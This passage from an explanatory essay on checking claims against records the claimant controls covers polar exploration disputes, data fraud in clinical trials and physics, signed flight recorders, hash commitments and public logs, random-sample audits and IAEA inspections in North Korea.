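The Society then paid the Foundation for a full investigation and gave Davies an office at its headquarters. He and his colleagues went through 225 cubic feet of papers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Peary Reached Pole After All, Study Says*. In December 1989 they reported that Peary's last camp was no more than five miles from the Pole.

The Foundation's most original evidence came from photographs. In 1917 a sceptic, Thomas Hall, had argued that the shadows in Peary's published pictures looked wrong for the Pole. But editors at Peary's publisher had washed out most of the shadows on the snow while trying to bring out the faces. In the Society's files, the Foundation found photographs with clear shadows.

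The sun's rays are parallel. In a photograph, the lines that join objects to their shadows therefore converge on a single point, often outside the frame, as railway tracks do in a drawing. Suppose that the photographer held the camera level, that its lens has focal length f, and that the point lies a distance x to the side of the picture's centre and y above or below it. The sun's height h then follows from

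tan h = y / √(f² + x²)

If the camera was tilted, the analyst must find the horizon and correct for the tilt. The Los Angeles Times' *Peary's Place Beyond a Shadow of Doubt* (1989) describes how the Foundation analyzed a picture of two of Peary's Inuit companions. Its analysts drew lines from a tuft of fur on one man's knee and from the edges of small snow mounds to their shadows, and calculated that the sun was 6.45 degrees above the horizon. The almanac for 1909 gives 6.42 degrees at the Pole at about the time Peary supposedly took the picture. The difference of 0.03 degrees corresponds to about two nautical miles.

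One height gives only a line on the map, so the Foundation analysed 13 photographs from three different times and compared the results. It concluded that he was probably within five miles of the position he reported, and ruled out more than 15 miles.

Rawlins replied that the images were too fuzzy for this method, which demands great precision because five miles on the ice is a twelfth of a degree in the sky. With a hypothetical focal length of 120 millimetres, that is less than a fifth of a millimetre on the negative. Averaging several pictures reduces random errors in drawing the lines, but not errors that all the pictures share. A 2% error in the focal length alone would shift each line by about eight miles. Standish contends that only one of the photographs Peary submitted held any information about position, and that even this one was very uncertain.

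The analysts also needed to know when Peary took each picture. At a camp 100 miles from the Pole, the sun would move more than a degree and a half above and below its height at the Pole each day, passing through the right height twice. Peary could have used a sextant to time his pictures for those moments, but he had little reason to, since the technique of measuring shadows in photographs dates from the Second World War. He probably never expected anyone to measure the shadows, which makes them better evidence in this respect than his sextant readings.

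The Foundation next compared Peary's depth soundings with modern profiles of the sea floor and reported that they supported his account. This was a good test for the part of the route where his line touched bottom, but not for the Pole, where the line ran out before reaching it.

The Foundation could offer only explanations for the diary. According to the Los Angeles Times, it suggested that Peary had written his famous words on a page from another notebook because that notebook was closer to hand, or because he intended to publish them. Both explanations are possible, but he could also have written the page weeks later. In response to Herbert's argument about drift, the Foundation argued that winds had pushed Peary east while the ice carried him west, and that the two roughly cancelled out. It also said that Peary could keep a straight course by steering on the noon sun, and that skilled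 drivers had often matched his speeds. These arguments show that he could have reached the Pole, but not that he did.

Rawlins said of the report, "This is a sad day for science," and Herbert also rejected its conclusions. The critics could point out that the Society had sponsored Peary's expedition, defended him for eighty years and paid for the study. But the Society had also commissioned Herbert, who reached the opposite conclusion from the same papers, so its funding alone does not explain the result. A greater weakness is that the Foundation said reading Peary's private papers had convinced it of his integrity. The three judges of 1909 had also relied on their opinion of his character.

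Peary's defenders and critics met on a panel at the United States Naval Institute in April 1990. Gibbons and Heckathorn (1991) thought the critics had won, as the title of their account, *Peary claims are debunked at Naval Institute*, shows. Starpath, which sells the Foundation's report, says in *Peary at the Pole* that the report settled the question "once and for all".

### Cook's notebook in Copenhagen

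Cook's records did more to resolve his case. The historian Robert Bryce studied a photographic copy, held in Copenhagen, of the notebook Cook kept on his polar journey. Bryce (2014) compared it with Cook's later accounts and found that Cook had moved his starting date back by a week, failed to report several delays, and left out a long detour. Cook reached Cape Thomas Hubbard, where he was to leave land for the sea ice, well after 1 April 1908.

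Cook claimed to have left land at the cape on 18 March and reached the Pole, about 520 nautical miles away, on 21 April. His published dates required about 15 miles a day. Leaving on 1 April would have required 26, and Bryce believes Cook reached the cape even later. Bryce argues that an experienced explorer would have known that setting out so late was suicidal. He also notes that Cook tried to lay supplies along a different return route from his Inuit support party's, and infers that Cook was planning a hoax before he reached the Arctic Ocean.

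The notebook that Bryce used begins on 19 February 1908. The typed copy that Cook's secretary gave the Danish commission, with assurances that it was complete, began on 18 March, so it left out the weeks in which Cook was falling behind. The university also saw original diaries, in January 1910, but Bryce had more versions to compare because Cook had since published books.

Cook altered or destroyed some of his records, and Bryce concedes that any full account of the journey still involves some speculation. The finding about the dates is stronger than the finding about the plan, because a late arrival at the coast rules out the published journey whatever Cook intended. The supplies are evidence of his intentions only if Bryce has read Cook's reasons correctly.

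### Byrd's erased readings

On 9 May 1926 the American naval officer Richard Byrd and his pilot, Floyd Bennett, flew north from Spitsbergen and returned fifteen and a half hours later, saying they had flown over the North Pole. A committee of the National Geographic Society reviewed Byrd's records and gave him a medal. Seventy years later Raimund Goerler, an archivist at Ohio State University, found Byrd's diary in a mislabelled box, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New Clues Add Doubt to Byrd’s Claim of North Pole Primacy*.

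The engines were so loud that Byrd used the diary to pass notes to Bennett. He complained that Bennett was steering too far to the right, warned of an oil leak, and later wrote, "We should be at the Pole now. Make a circle." The notes contradict a 1971 book's claim that the two men merely circled out of sight of land, and Goerler, in *Richard E. Byrd and the North Pole Flight of 1926*, considers the notes clear evidence of a real attempt.

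Byrd also worked out sextant readings in the diary and erased two of the calculations, but both are still legible. Rawlins took the erased figure for 7:07 as the plane's true position, which put Byrd 136 nautical miles south of where he needed to be to reach the Pole two hours later. On this reading, Byrd turned back because of the oil leak and then changed his figures. Rawlins (2009), in *Byrd's heroic 1926 North Pole failure*, says the diary shows "clearly" that the two men never reached the Pole.

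William Molett, a retired Air Force navigator who also defends Peary, argued that the same erasure was an honest correction, because the erased position fits none of Byrd's earlier calculations, while the one he left in place does fit them. Goerler asked Gerald Newsom, an astronomer with no previous opinion about the flight, to examine the figures. Newsom at first found them inconclusive and thought they were better evidence of Byrd's exhaustion than of his latitude. In a 2013 study, he suggested that Byrd had fallen as much as 80 miles short of the Pole, without accusing Byrd of deceit, according to Live Science's *Did Admiral Byrd Fly Over the North Pole or Not?*.

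Goerler, who worked at a research centre named after Byrd, asks why a forger would erase so badly, and why Byrd twice mentioned the diary in print if it could expose him. These are fair questions, but they bear more on Byrd's honesty than on where he was. The full set of documents that Byrd gave his reviewers in 1926 appears to be lost, so nobody can now check everything they relied on.

### Why Crowhurst's logbooks ended the argument

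On 10 July 1969, the Royal Mail ship Picardy found Donald Crowhurst's yacht drifting in the mid-Atlantic with nobody aboard. According to findingDulcinea, the logbooks he left behind indicated that he had never left the Atlantic, although he had been radioing positions as if he were sailing around the world.

Two reporters brought the logbooks to the Sunday Times, which had organised the race. Craig Rich, a navigation expert who had estimated the competitors' positions for the paper, told its editor, Harold Evans, that Crowhurst had not gone round the world. Rich recalled, in a book that Yachting Monthly describes, that Evans asked whether people would find out if the paper kept silent. Evans held the story for ten days and then called a press conference. The paper had good reason to want another explanation but evidently could not find one.

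Crowhurst plotted false positions for the people who would judge his voyage, but he also needed to know where he really was, and a record kept for that purpose was useful to him only if it was true. Byrd's notes to Bennett were also useful only if true, which is why they were such effective evidence against the story that the plane had only circled. Peary's diary is harder to classify, because he took it to Congress himself and his own defenders suggest that he wrote its most important page for publication.

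Crowhurst's working record also contradicted his radio messages, which people on shore had already received, so he could not have revised them to match. An honest sailor who had rounded the globe would almost never leave a log that kept him in the Atlantic, but an honest navigator might well erase a mistake. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an erased reading like Byrd's would turn up after three in ten honest flights and five in ten dishonest ones. A reviewer who initially thought honesty and fraud equally likely would then put the chance that Byrd was honest at about 38%, which is far from proof of fraud. If one honest circumnavigator in a thousand left a log like Crowhurst's, and half of all cheats did, the same reviewer would put the chance that Crowhurst was honest at about 0.2%. Rawlins thought he had found an equally plain contradiction in Peary's papers, but the figures were from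 the wrong expedition.

When an explorer's own record is ambiguous, outsiders need evidence he did not control. In 1960 a Swedish meteorologist, Gösta Liljequist, examined the weather records for Byrd's flight and found no wind strong enough to explain his speed, but a navigation expert later questioned the evidence. Byrd could have left a better trace at the Pole. The airship Norge, with Amundsen aboard, flew over it three days after him, and Rawlins argues that its crew could have seen the hundreds of American flags that Byrd failed to drop there. Molett answers that Byrd may have left the flags behind to save weight, and that the crew might have missed them anyway. Byrd's papers show that he later gave the flags to prominent supporters.

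## What do scientific reviewers find when they obtain the raw data?

Each polar dispute depended on one traveller's papers, so it is hard to know how typical the results were. Journal editors see far more claims, and some have kept count of what happened when they asked for the raw data.

*False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (Carlisle, 2020) describes how an editor of that medical journal checked for false data in all 526 randomised controlled trials submitted between February 2017 and March 2020. In these trials, researchers assign patients to treatments at random and compare the outcomes. For 373 of the trials, the editor had only the paper, which gives summaries such as the average age in each group. For the other 153, he also had the individual patient data, a spreadsheet with a row for each patient and a column for each measurement.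 He found false data in 67 of the 153 trials with individual patient data (44%) and in 6 of the 373 without it (2%).

He counted data as false when authors had copied tables or figures from published work, when spreadsheet rows or columns repeated one another, when values were impossible, or when calculations were wrong, so an honest mistake could count. He called a trial a "zombie" when it had so much false data that he thought a journal would have retracted it (withdrawn it after publication). He judged 40 of the trials with spreadsheets (26%) and 3 of those without (1%) to be zombies. He had no fixed threshold, and he calls his reliance on his own opinion the most important problem with the paper.

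The two groups of trials differed in more than their spreadsheets, because Carlisle at first asked for patient data only when he was already suspicious, for example because of an author's earlier false data or an incredible result. From early 2019, the journal routinely asked for patient data for papers from seven countries that submitted many, including China, Egypt, Japan and South Korea. The table splits his totals at March 2019, when the new policy began to affect the numbers.

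| Trials submitted | How the journal chose whom to ask | False data, with spreadsheet | False data, without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before March 2019 | Suspicion | 8 of 16 (50%) | 4 of 298 (1%) |
| After March 2019 | Mostly by country | 59 of 137 (43%) | 2 of 75 (3%) |

Suspicion of particular trials cannot explain most of the 43% in the second row, but the mix of countries affects that figure. Among all the trials with spreadsheets, he found false data in 2 of 11 from Japan, 27 of 56 from mainland China and 9 of 10 from Egypt. He also knew each trial's country when he judged it, and he asks in the paper whether his own bias magnified the differences between countries.

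One trial, which he read first without the patient data and then with it, gives better evidence that the spreadsheets themselves made the difference. He had edited it through five revisions before the journal published it in March 2019. The journal asked for the patient data that same month. When he sorted the spreadsheet's 536 rows by age, height and weight, he saw that it contained many copied segments. Selection can't explain the difference, because the same person read the same trial both times.

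To learn how common false data are, a journal would have to request the raw data for every trial submitted to it. Anaesthesia came close. *Ask, and it shall be given you* (Bramley, 2024) reports that, for nine months from June 2023, the journal requested patient data and statistical code for every trial it sent out for peer review. This excluded trials that editors rejected without review.

### Copied patients

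Suppose a researcher measures 50 patients, pastes the same 50 rows in again, and reports a trial of 100. The average stays the same and the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, falls by only half a percent, so the paper looks normal. But the uncertainty of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of patients, so the result looks about 30% more precise than it is. Anyone who has the spreadsheet can find the duplication by sorting the rows, because every patient appears twice.

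Occasionally, summary data are enough to reveal the problem. One zombie trial that Carlisle identified without individual patient data reported 32 rates, such as 26 patients out of 100, and every numerator was even. Counting 50 patients twice would produce that pattern. If odd and even counts were equally likely and independent, the probability of getting 32 even numerators by chance would be about one in four billion.

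Partial copying is harder to see, so he also looked for repeated sequences of digits. The last digit of many measurements is close to random. A column of 100 such measurements contains 4,278 pairs of runs of eight consecutive last digits, and each pair has a one in 100 million chance of matching. A repeated run should therefore occur by accident in about one column in 23,000. Real measurements are less evenly spread, so he drew repeatedly from the values in the spreadsheet and counted how often similar sequences appeared by chance.

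Some copying shows up only when a reviewer compares files. One group of authors submitted three trials that shared some participants, with ages, heights or weights changed. The reviewer in this case noticed only when he looked at the three spreadsheets together.

All these methods look for patterns, and he could rarely tell whether any single value was true. He also missed some problems. In one trial that the journal had provisionally accepted, he did not notice repeated sequences until the fourth revision. The authors then explained that an uncredited medical student had made up the data.

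Without such a confession, a copied block doesn't show who copied it or why. *Accuracy and distribution of baseline categorical variables and p-values*, a paper about spine trials, argues that data checks can establish errors and impossible values, but only an investigation can separate fraud from an honest mistake. It criticizes an earlier study that found no sign of fraud in a set of these trials and suggested that readers could generally assume they were genuine. A spreadsheet that passes Carlisle's checks can't be assumed genuine either, since he knows he missed some false data.

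### What authors do when someone asks

Many authors withdraw their papers when an editor asks for the raw data. In *No raw data, no science*, Miyakawa (2020) describes handling 180 manuscripts as editor-in-chief of the journal *Molecular Brain*. He sent 41 of them back before review with a request for raw data, and the authors withdrew 21. Of the 20 that were resubmitted, he rejected 19 because the data were insufficient and later accepted the other one. In seven of the 19, the raw data did not match the results in the paper. Nine had only some of the data or none, and two had duplicated or improperly spliced images.

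Miyakawa suspects that in some of these cases the data never existed. But he asked for data only when the results looked "too beautiful to be true", with very small error bars or huge effects, so the 40 failures can't be generalized to the other 139 manuscripts. They may not even include the worst fabrications because, as he points out, a more careful fabricator would have made the results look realistic and would not have been asked for the data.

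Withdrawing a paper was also easy, because an author could send it to a journal that asked for less, and 14 of the 40 papers later appeared elsewhere. This makes the failure to supply raw data weaker evidence against an author, since an honest one with a disorderly archive might also withdraw. Miyakawa's letters had also asked for exact statistical results and for corrections where authors had run several tests. These requests may have deterred some authors, although he doubts that this was the main reason.

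Twelve of the 14 papers appeared in journals that require or recommend that authors give raw data to readers who ask. Miyakawa asked all twelve groups of authors for their data. Ten did not respond. One sent data for a single sample in each condition instead of six, and another refused because the data contained something new. He had asked only for images of protein bands, and he wonders what in them could be worth keeping secret.

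Gabelica and colleagues (2022) tested such promises on a much larger scale, with 1,792 papers whose authors had said they would share data on reasonable request. According to *Breaking the silence of sharing data in medical research*, 1,669 authors declined or did not respond, and only 123 (6.9%) supplied usable data. *Data Sharing and Reanalyses Among Randomized Clinical Trials Published in Surgical Journals* reports an even lower rate, 4 of 130 trials. Five of the 130 had published an offer to share on request, but the researchers got no reply from any of them. Among the other trials' authors who replied, eleven refused, most often citing a lack of ethics approval, and four agreed but never sent anything.

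Refusals this common are very weak evidence of fraud. Suppose that 5% of papers contain false data and that all their authors refuse to share it. If 93.1% of all authors refuse, a refusal raises the probability of false data from 5% to only about 5.4%. Refusing an editor before publication is stronger evidence, because the author then has something to gain by producing the files.

### Investigations that never saw the raw data

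A formal inquiry has more power than a letter from a reader, but it cannot examine files that no longer exist. In 2002 managers at Bell Labs, an American industrial laboratory, formed a five-member committee to investigate Jan Hendrik Schön, a physicist there who had reported a series of breakthroughs. Critics had challenged 25 of his papers. One committee member worked at Bell Labs and another at a spin-off from its parent company, Lucent, according to Physics Today's *Investigation finds that one Lucent physicist engaged in scientific misconduct*.

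*Report of the Investigation Committee on the Possibility of Scientific Misconduct* (Beasley, Datta and colleagues, 2002) explains that Schön had built nearly all the devices and made nearly all the measurements alone. No colleague had witnessed any of the most significant results. He had deleted almost all his raw files, reportedly because his old computer lacked memory, and no working devices remained. The equipment used in many key experiments no longer gave the same results. The committee therefore could not directly confirm or refute his claims.

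The committee did have electronic drafts of many of the papers, with the processed numbers behind the graphs embedded in them, so it could compare curves precisely. It found that Schön had used the same data for different materials or devices, and had sometimes plotted a mathematical function as if it were a measurement. One figure on superconductivity in the plastic polythiophene showed the same curves several times. Schön acknowledged many of the substitutions, and said that some could have been honest mistakes and that others were meant to give a more convincing picture of effects he had really seen. The committee found misconduct in 16 of 24 allegations and called six of the others "troubling" but not proven. Bell Labs fired Schön immediately after the misconduct finding.

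The published curves were enough to judge Schön's conduct, because separate experiments do not produce identical noise, but not to judge the physics, since an effect could be real even if its graph was invented. The committee thought his failure to keep the raw files made matters worse, but it based its findings of misconduct on the copied and invented curves rather than on the deletion.

Two COVID-19 papers published in 2020 relied on patient records held by a company called Surgisphere. The company refused to give the dataset to independent reviewers, and both papers were retracted that year, within an hour of each other. Carlisle writes that all but one of the authors had been unable to access the data. He calls it illogical for them to have said that they could "no longer vouch" for it, presumably because they had never been able to. The retractions established that no independent person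 could support the papers, but like Copenhagen's verdict on Cook's typed copies, they left open whether the claims were true.

### Four inquiries at Rochester

In 2020 Ranga Dias, a physicist at the University of Rochester, and his colleagues announced that a compound of carbon, sulphur and hydrogen could superconduct, or carry electricity without resistance, at 15°C under enormous pressure. Earlier superconductors had needed much lower temperatures. Other physicists soon questioned how the group had processed its data.

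The instruments in such an experiment pick up a signal from the apparatus as well as from the sample, so researchers estimate this background and subtract it. Suppose a reading is 1,000 units and the sample contributes 2. An error of 0.2% in the background could create or erase the effect. Readers who see only the subtracted curve cannot tell how much of it comes from the sample. *Superconductivity ‘damaged’ as researchers look to move on from retractions* (Banks, 2023) reports that Nature retracted the paper in September 2022 over a non-standard way of subtracting the background. All nine authors disagreed with the decision.

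Rochester held three internal inquiries and announced that they had found no evidence of misconduct. It did not release the full details, so outsiders could not tell which files the investigators had opened. Inside Higher Ed, citing Nature, reported that the investigators did not interview the graduate students who were sceptical of the results. In August 2023 the university announced another investigation, and the students say its investigators did interview them.

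Meanwhile, Physical Review Letters retracted another of Dias's papers, on a different material, after four independent experts expressed "serious doubts about the origins" of three of its curves. In March 2023 Nature had published his claim about a second superconductor, which needed far less pressure. The physicist David Ceperley, who wrote Nature's commentary on that claim, told Banks that he had received only the accepted manuscript, without the data files or the referees' comments. By late September, eight of the paper's eleven authors had asked Nature to retract it, and the journal did so in November, though Dias stood by his results.

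The fourth inquiry, by a panel of physicists, concluded that Dias had engaged in research misconduct, according to a university statement quoted by Inside Higher Ed. He no longer works at the university. The panel's report, made public through court documents, describes several instances of fabricated and falsified data.

The data may not fully explain why the last panel reached a different conclusion from the first three inquiries. The panel did investigate the reliability of the data in several papers, but it also heard from witnesses whom the earlier investigators had not interviewed, and it began after journals had retracted some of his work. Any of these could have changed the result. Because the university did not disclose the details of the first three inquiries, their finding of no misconduct gave outsiders little reason for confidence even at the time.

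Other physicists tried and failed to repeat the 2023 superconductivity result from Dias's group. But the group had reported that only about 35% of its samples were superconducting at high temperatures, so a bad sample could always explain a failure. Russell Hemley, at the University of Illinois Chicago, found evidence of superconductivity in material that Dias's team had prepared, so he could check the team's measurements but not whether anyone else could make the material.

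### Experiments that leave no file

With a success rate of 35%, a reviewer also needs to know what happened to the other samples. Leaving out failed attempts can make an effect appear where there is none. Suppose a laboratory runs 20 small trials of a treatment that does nothing. By the usual statistical standard, about one will appear to show an effect. If the laboratory submits that one with its full spreadsheet, a reviewer using Carlisle's methods will find nothing wrong, because every number in the spreadsheet is real.

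To catch this, the reviewer needs evidence from outside the files that the other 19 trials took place. Public registers of clinical trials can provide it, because researchers use them to describe a study before it starts. Carlisle compared submissions with these plans. Most laboratory experiments have no such register, and the only sign of a failed attempt may be an entry in an instrument's log or an order for materials. If the laboratory controls those records too, they are much weaker evidence.

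File histories can help reviewers judge whether data are authentic. Computers usually record when a file was created or last changed, and a spreadsheet may keep the formulas behind its numbers. If a data file is newer than the paper it supports, or if a formula generates a column of supposed measurements, the author needs to explain why. The explanation may be innocent, since copying a file can give it a new date. An author who controls the computer can also change its clock, so an ordinary file history is weak evidence that the data are authentic.

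### Reasons for withholding data, and ways to inspect it anyway

Authors can have good reasons for not publishing their data. In a survey of researchers in complementary and alternative medicine (*Complementary, alternative, and integrative medicine researchers' practices and perceived barriers*), 37% said they were concerned about unintended uses of the data, 32% about misinterpretation, 32% about control of intellectual property and 29% about patients' privacy. About a quarter did not know how to prepare data for sharing.

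Removing patients' names does not end the concern about privacy. A row that gives a patient's age, sex, hospital and date of operation may fit only one person, whom a neighbour could recognise. Companies worry that a rival could learn from a trial that cost them a great deal to run. Checking data also takes time. Carlisle spent more than 24 hours on the spreadsheet of the zombie trial his journal had published. Miyakawa concedes that large files, such as videos of animal behaviour, are costly to store. From March 2020 his journal required authors to deposit their data before publication, but it could make exceptions for confidential personal information and for data owned by someone else, if the authors gave reasons and the editors approved.

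Controlled access lets outsiders check data without making it public. An archive holds the data and admits approved researchers, who submit a plan and sign an agreement not to identify patients or pass the data on. They often have to work on the archive's computers, and before they can take any tables away, staff check that the tables don't reveal anyone's identity. Researchers can still sort the rows and look for duplicates.

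Controlled access protects privacy better than it protects commercial secrets, because a rival's scientist may also apply. If the claimant approves the applications, it can turn away its critics, so an independent committee is a better choice. A researcher who finds a suspicious block of patients may not be allowed to publish their records, so readers would have to trust her description.

Re-analysis by a regulator addresses the commercial objection more directly, because the company shows its data only to officials who must keep it confidential. In the United States, companies that want to sell a new drug give patient-level data to the Food and Drug Administration, whose statisticians can run the analyses again. A company that wants to sell there can't go to a more lenient regulator, as Miyakawa's authors could go to another journal. But the statisticians work from the files the company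 submitted, so, like the two men who recalculated Peary's position, they can't tell whether anyone made the measurements. To find that out, inspectors have to visit the hospitals and compare the submitted data with the patients' medical records.

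## How can an inspector test records that the other side keeps?

Drug inspectors usually reach a hospital after the trial is over and have to work with whatever records its staff kept. An inspector who can set rules before the event can get better evidence by requiring the claimant to use a particular instrument, bring a witness or hand over a copy the same day. Glider pilots have flown under such rules for decades. A pilot who claims a distance or height record often flies alone and out of sight and, like Peary, brings home the only evidence.

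### Instruments that sign their records

For much of the twentieth century, the evidence for a glider pilot's claim came from a barograph, which records air pressure as a line on a slowly turning drum. Pressure falls as the glider climbs, so the line shows how high the pilot went and whether he landed on the way. An official observer, authorised by the national gliding body to oversee claims, sealed the barograph before take-off and opened it after landing. The seal stopped the pilot from altering the line during the flight, and the observer could confirm which flight it came from. Hang-glider pilots can still use a barograph. The Fédération Aéronautique Internationale (FAI), which ratifies records in air sports, has a form for barograph evidence and prefers a barograph whose clock agrees with the observer's (FAI, 2025).

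FAI's *Official Observer & Pilot Guide* (2024) tells observers to collect evidence that will satisfy an independent examiner later. Observers may approve a claim only if they are satisfied that it is correct and complete. If two sets of pressure readings give different heights, the one less favourable to the pilot counts. The pilot must prove the claim, down to small details. According to the guide, most rejected claims fail because evidence is missing or faulty.

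Most pilots now carry an electronic flight recorder, which saves the glider's position from satellite signals every few seconds and adds a digital signature to the file. The recorder calculates the signature from the file and a secret number, called the private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't produce a new one. BlueFlyVario (2021), which makes flight instruments, explains that a validation program checks whether the file matches its signature and whether the signature came from the maker's device. If the pilot changes one digit of a latitude, the file fails the check.

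The check depends on keeping the private key secret, since a pilot who extracted it could sign anything. A typical approved recorder therefore has an internal switch that erases the key when someone opens the case. FAI's *Technical Specification for IGC-Approved GNSS Flight Recorders* (2024) also has rules for the seal on the case and the wires that pass through it. Manufacturers must disclose some security details to a committee whose members keep them confidential, so pilots and observers rely on a design that few of them could inspect. FAI's *IGC-Approvals for GNSS Flight Recorders* lists 62 main types of approved recorder, which fall into three levels. According to FAI, only the highest level is good enough for a world record.

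Flytec, another manufacturer, says in a manual that its signed files are "fraud proof" and that pilots no longer need photographs or observers for national performance flights. That description is accurate only for changes made after the recorder signs the file. A pilot could lend the recorder to a friend with a faster aircraft, or feed it false satellite signals from a small transmitter. He could also start an engine, which many gliders have, so recorders log cockpit noise. Because the signature doesn't prove that the file records the claimed flight, the FAI guide still has an observer check how the pilot installed the recorder for badges and records.

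### Commitments, timestamps and public logs

Claimants without a sealed instrument can still fix a record at a particular time, and people did so long before computers. In 1610 Galileo wanted credit for a discovery about Saturn before he was ready to announce it. He sent out 37 scrambled letters that, in the right order, spelled "I have observed the highest planet to be triple" in Latin. His telescope was too weak to show that the extra bodies were rings. Johannes Kepler, trying to solve the puzzle, rearranged the same letters into a greeting to two moons of Mars. Because the letters could form either sentence, they did not tie Galileo to one claim.

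A modern commitment uses a hash function, a public procedure that turns any file into a short string of characters called a hash. The widely used SHA-256 produces a 64-character hash for a file of any size. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing even a comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash, or to work out an unknown file from its hash.

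The claimant calculates the hash of his record and publishes it on, say, 1 March. In September he gives the file to a reviewer, who calculates its hash and compares it with the published one. If the two match, the file is the one that existed on 1 March. The claimant doesn't have to reveal the file's contents before September. An AI developer could commit to a checkpoint or an evaluation transcript in the same way.

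The hash of a short record can reveal its contents. If the file contains only "yes" or "no", anyone can hash both words and see which hash matches. The claimant therefore adds a long random number to the file before hashing it, and reveals the number along with the file.

If the claimant keeps the hash to himself, he can lie about when he made it. A trusted timestamp prevents this. The claimant sends the hash, but not the file, to a timestamping service, which adds the date and time, signs the result and sends it back. A dishonest service could still backdate a stamp, so some services make their own records hard to change. From 1995 the American company Surety combined its customers' hashes into one and printed it each week among the notices in the New York Times. If the company had later backdated a file, its records would no longer have matched the printed hash.

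A timestamp shows only the latest date a file could have been written, and the file may be years older. A claimant who needs to rule this out can include in the file something nobody could have known earlier, such as that day's closing share prices. The file must then have been written between the close of trading and the time of the stamp.

An append-only public log does the same job for many records at once. It is a list to which anyone may add a hash but from which nobody can remove one unnoticed. Take a log of eight files:

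1. The operator hashes each file, which gives eight hashes.
2. He joins them in pairs and hashes each pair, which gives four. He repeats this to get two, and then one, called the root.
3. He publishes the root.
4. To prove that the third file is in the log, he supplies the hash of the fourth file, the combined hash of the first two, and the combined hash of the last four.
5. The reviewer hashes the third file, combines it with those three in turn, and should arrive at the published root.

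The proof stays short as the log grows, needing only 20 hashes for a log of a million files. The operator can use a similar calculation to show that today's log contains everything in yesterday's, in the same order, but only if someone kept yesterday's root. The operator could also show different logs to different people, so those people must compare the roots they received. Web browsers already rely on public logs of this kind to expose false security certificates for websites.

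A log also makes it harder to commit to many predictions and reveal only the correct one, which single commitments don't prevent. A tipster can commit privately to all 1,024 possible lists of winners for ten tennis matches, which cannot be drawn, and later open only the correct list so that he seems to have predicted every result. If he has to post his commitments in a public log under his name, everyone can see that he made 1,024 of them. He can still hide this by posting each one under a different name, unless the log checks its users' identities.

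These tools all show that a file has not changed since a given time, but not that its contents were ever true. Crowhurst's radio messages worked much like commitments, because he could not take them back once people on shore had received them, but the positions he sent were false.

Early commitment makes lying harder, because the liar must choose his story before he knows what evidence will turn up. Cook moved his starting date back by a week and changed his food figures after a critic did the calculations. If he had been able to publish a hash of his notebook every evening, he would have been caught making either change, although he could still have written a false position each night.

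### Checking a random sample

Even with a fixed set of records, an inspector may not have time to read them all. If he picks records at random, he can calculate his chance of finding a false one. Let N be the number of records, d the number that are false, and n the number he checks. C(N, n) stands for the number of different ways to choose n records from N. The number of ways to choose n records and miss every false one is C(N−d, n), so the probability of finding at least one is

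P = 1 − C(N−d, n) / C(N, n)

Suppose two of ten records are false and an inspector checks three chosen at random. There are 120 ways to choose three records, and 56 of those choices include neither false one. The inspector therefore has a 64 in 120 chance, or 53%, of catching at least one false record. The table gives the chances for 1,000 records.

| False records | Check 100 | Check 260 | Check 500 |
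|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 26% | 50% |
| 2 | 19% | 45% | 75% |
| 10 | 65% | 95% | 99.9% |
| 50 | 99.6% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Sampling is a good way to detect widespread falsification, even in a large archive. If 1% of a hundred thousand records are false, about 300 random checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. But sampling will probably miss a single false record. If one is enough to support the whole claim, as one false sight at the Pole could have been, the inspector has to check nearly everything.

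An inspector who checks 260 out of 1,000 records will probably notice a problem if ten or more of the 1,000 are false. Finding nothing wrong in the sample doesn't prove that no record is false.

The formula also assumes that the claimant can't predict or influence the draw. If he learns which records the inspector wants before he hands anything over, he can repair those and leave the rest. To prevent this, the claimant first publishes a hash of every record, which commits him to its contents. The inspector draws record numbers only after that, by throwing dice in front of both sides if necessary. The claimant must then produce files that match the published hashes.

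It also assumes that the inspector recognises a false record. If he recognises only half of the false records he draws, his chance of catching at least one of ten by checking 260 records falls from 95% to about 75%. If he can test only for internal consistency and the forger was careful, his chance may be close to zero. The inspector needs something to compare each record with, as drug inspectors compare the submitted data with the hospital's own files.

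The inspector also cannot sample a record that the claimant never declared. A claimant with 990 true records and ten false or embarrassing ones can submit a list of only the 990, and no sample from that list will reveal a problem. Auditors deal with this by sampling in both directions. They pick entries from a company's stock list and look for the goods in the warehouse, and they also pick goods in the warehouse and look for them on the list. The second check can reveal an omission if the auditor can move around freely and knows about every warehouse.

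### Plutonium and waste that did not match

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) faces the same difficulty with countries. A country that joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) without nuclear weapons must give the agency an initial report of its nuclear material. Inspectors can measure the material in the report, but a country that wants a bomb would leave some out.

In its report of 4 May 1992, North Korea declared a small quantity of plutonium. It said it had separated the plutonium in 1990, in a single campaign, from damaged fuel rods out of its 5-megawatt experimental reactor. To separate plutonium, a plant dissolves used fuel and extracts the plutonium, leaving radioactive waste. Both the plutonium and the waste contain evidence of the fuel's history. The longer fuel stays in a reactor, the larger the share of heavier forms, or isotopes, in its plutonium, and the traces of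 plutonium left in the waste have the same mixture. Chemists can also estimate when the separation took place. Separation removes americium from the plutonium, but one isotope, plutonium-241, slowly turns into more americium, so the amount in the product shows how much time has passed.

IAEA inspectors sampled both the plutonium that North Korea had declared and the waste it had shown them. In a briefing to the UN Security Council, the agency's director general, Hans Blix, reported that the waste pointed to plutonium North Korea had not declared, and that the declared plutonium pointed to waste it had not shown (IAEA, 1993). He compared the plutonium and the waste to "two gloves which don't match" and said that there should be two more gloves somewhere. The analyses also suggested several reprocessing campaigns, not one.

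North Korea controlled the inspectors' access to the material but could not change its isotopic composition to match the report. This made the samples much better evidence than consistent ledgers. But the samples could not show how much plutonium the report had left out. Blix said the analysis could not distinguish grams, which could come from a laboratory experiment, from kilograms, which could be material for a bomb.

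To find out, the agency looked for the missing waste. A few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but according to Blix each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. Two officials who had visited a building near the plant in September 1992 were told that it had one storey, and saw military equipment inside. Satellite pictures taken during its construction later showed a lower storey, which landscaping had since hidden. Other pictures showed a second site, laid out like a waste store, where someone had covered the ground with earth, removed the road and planted trees.

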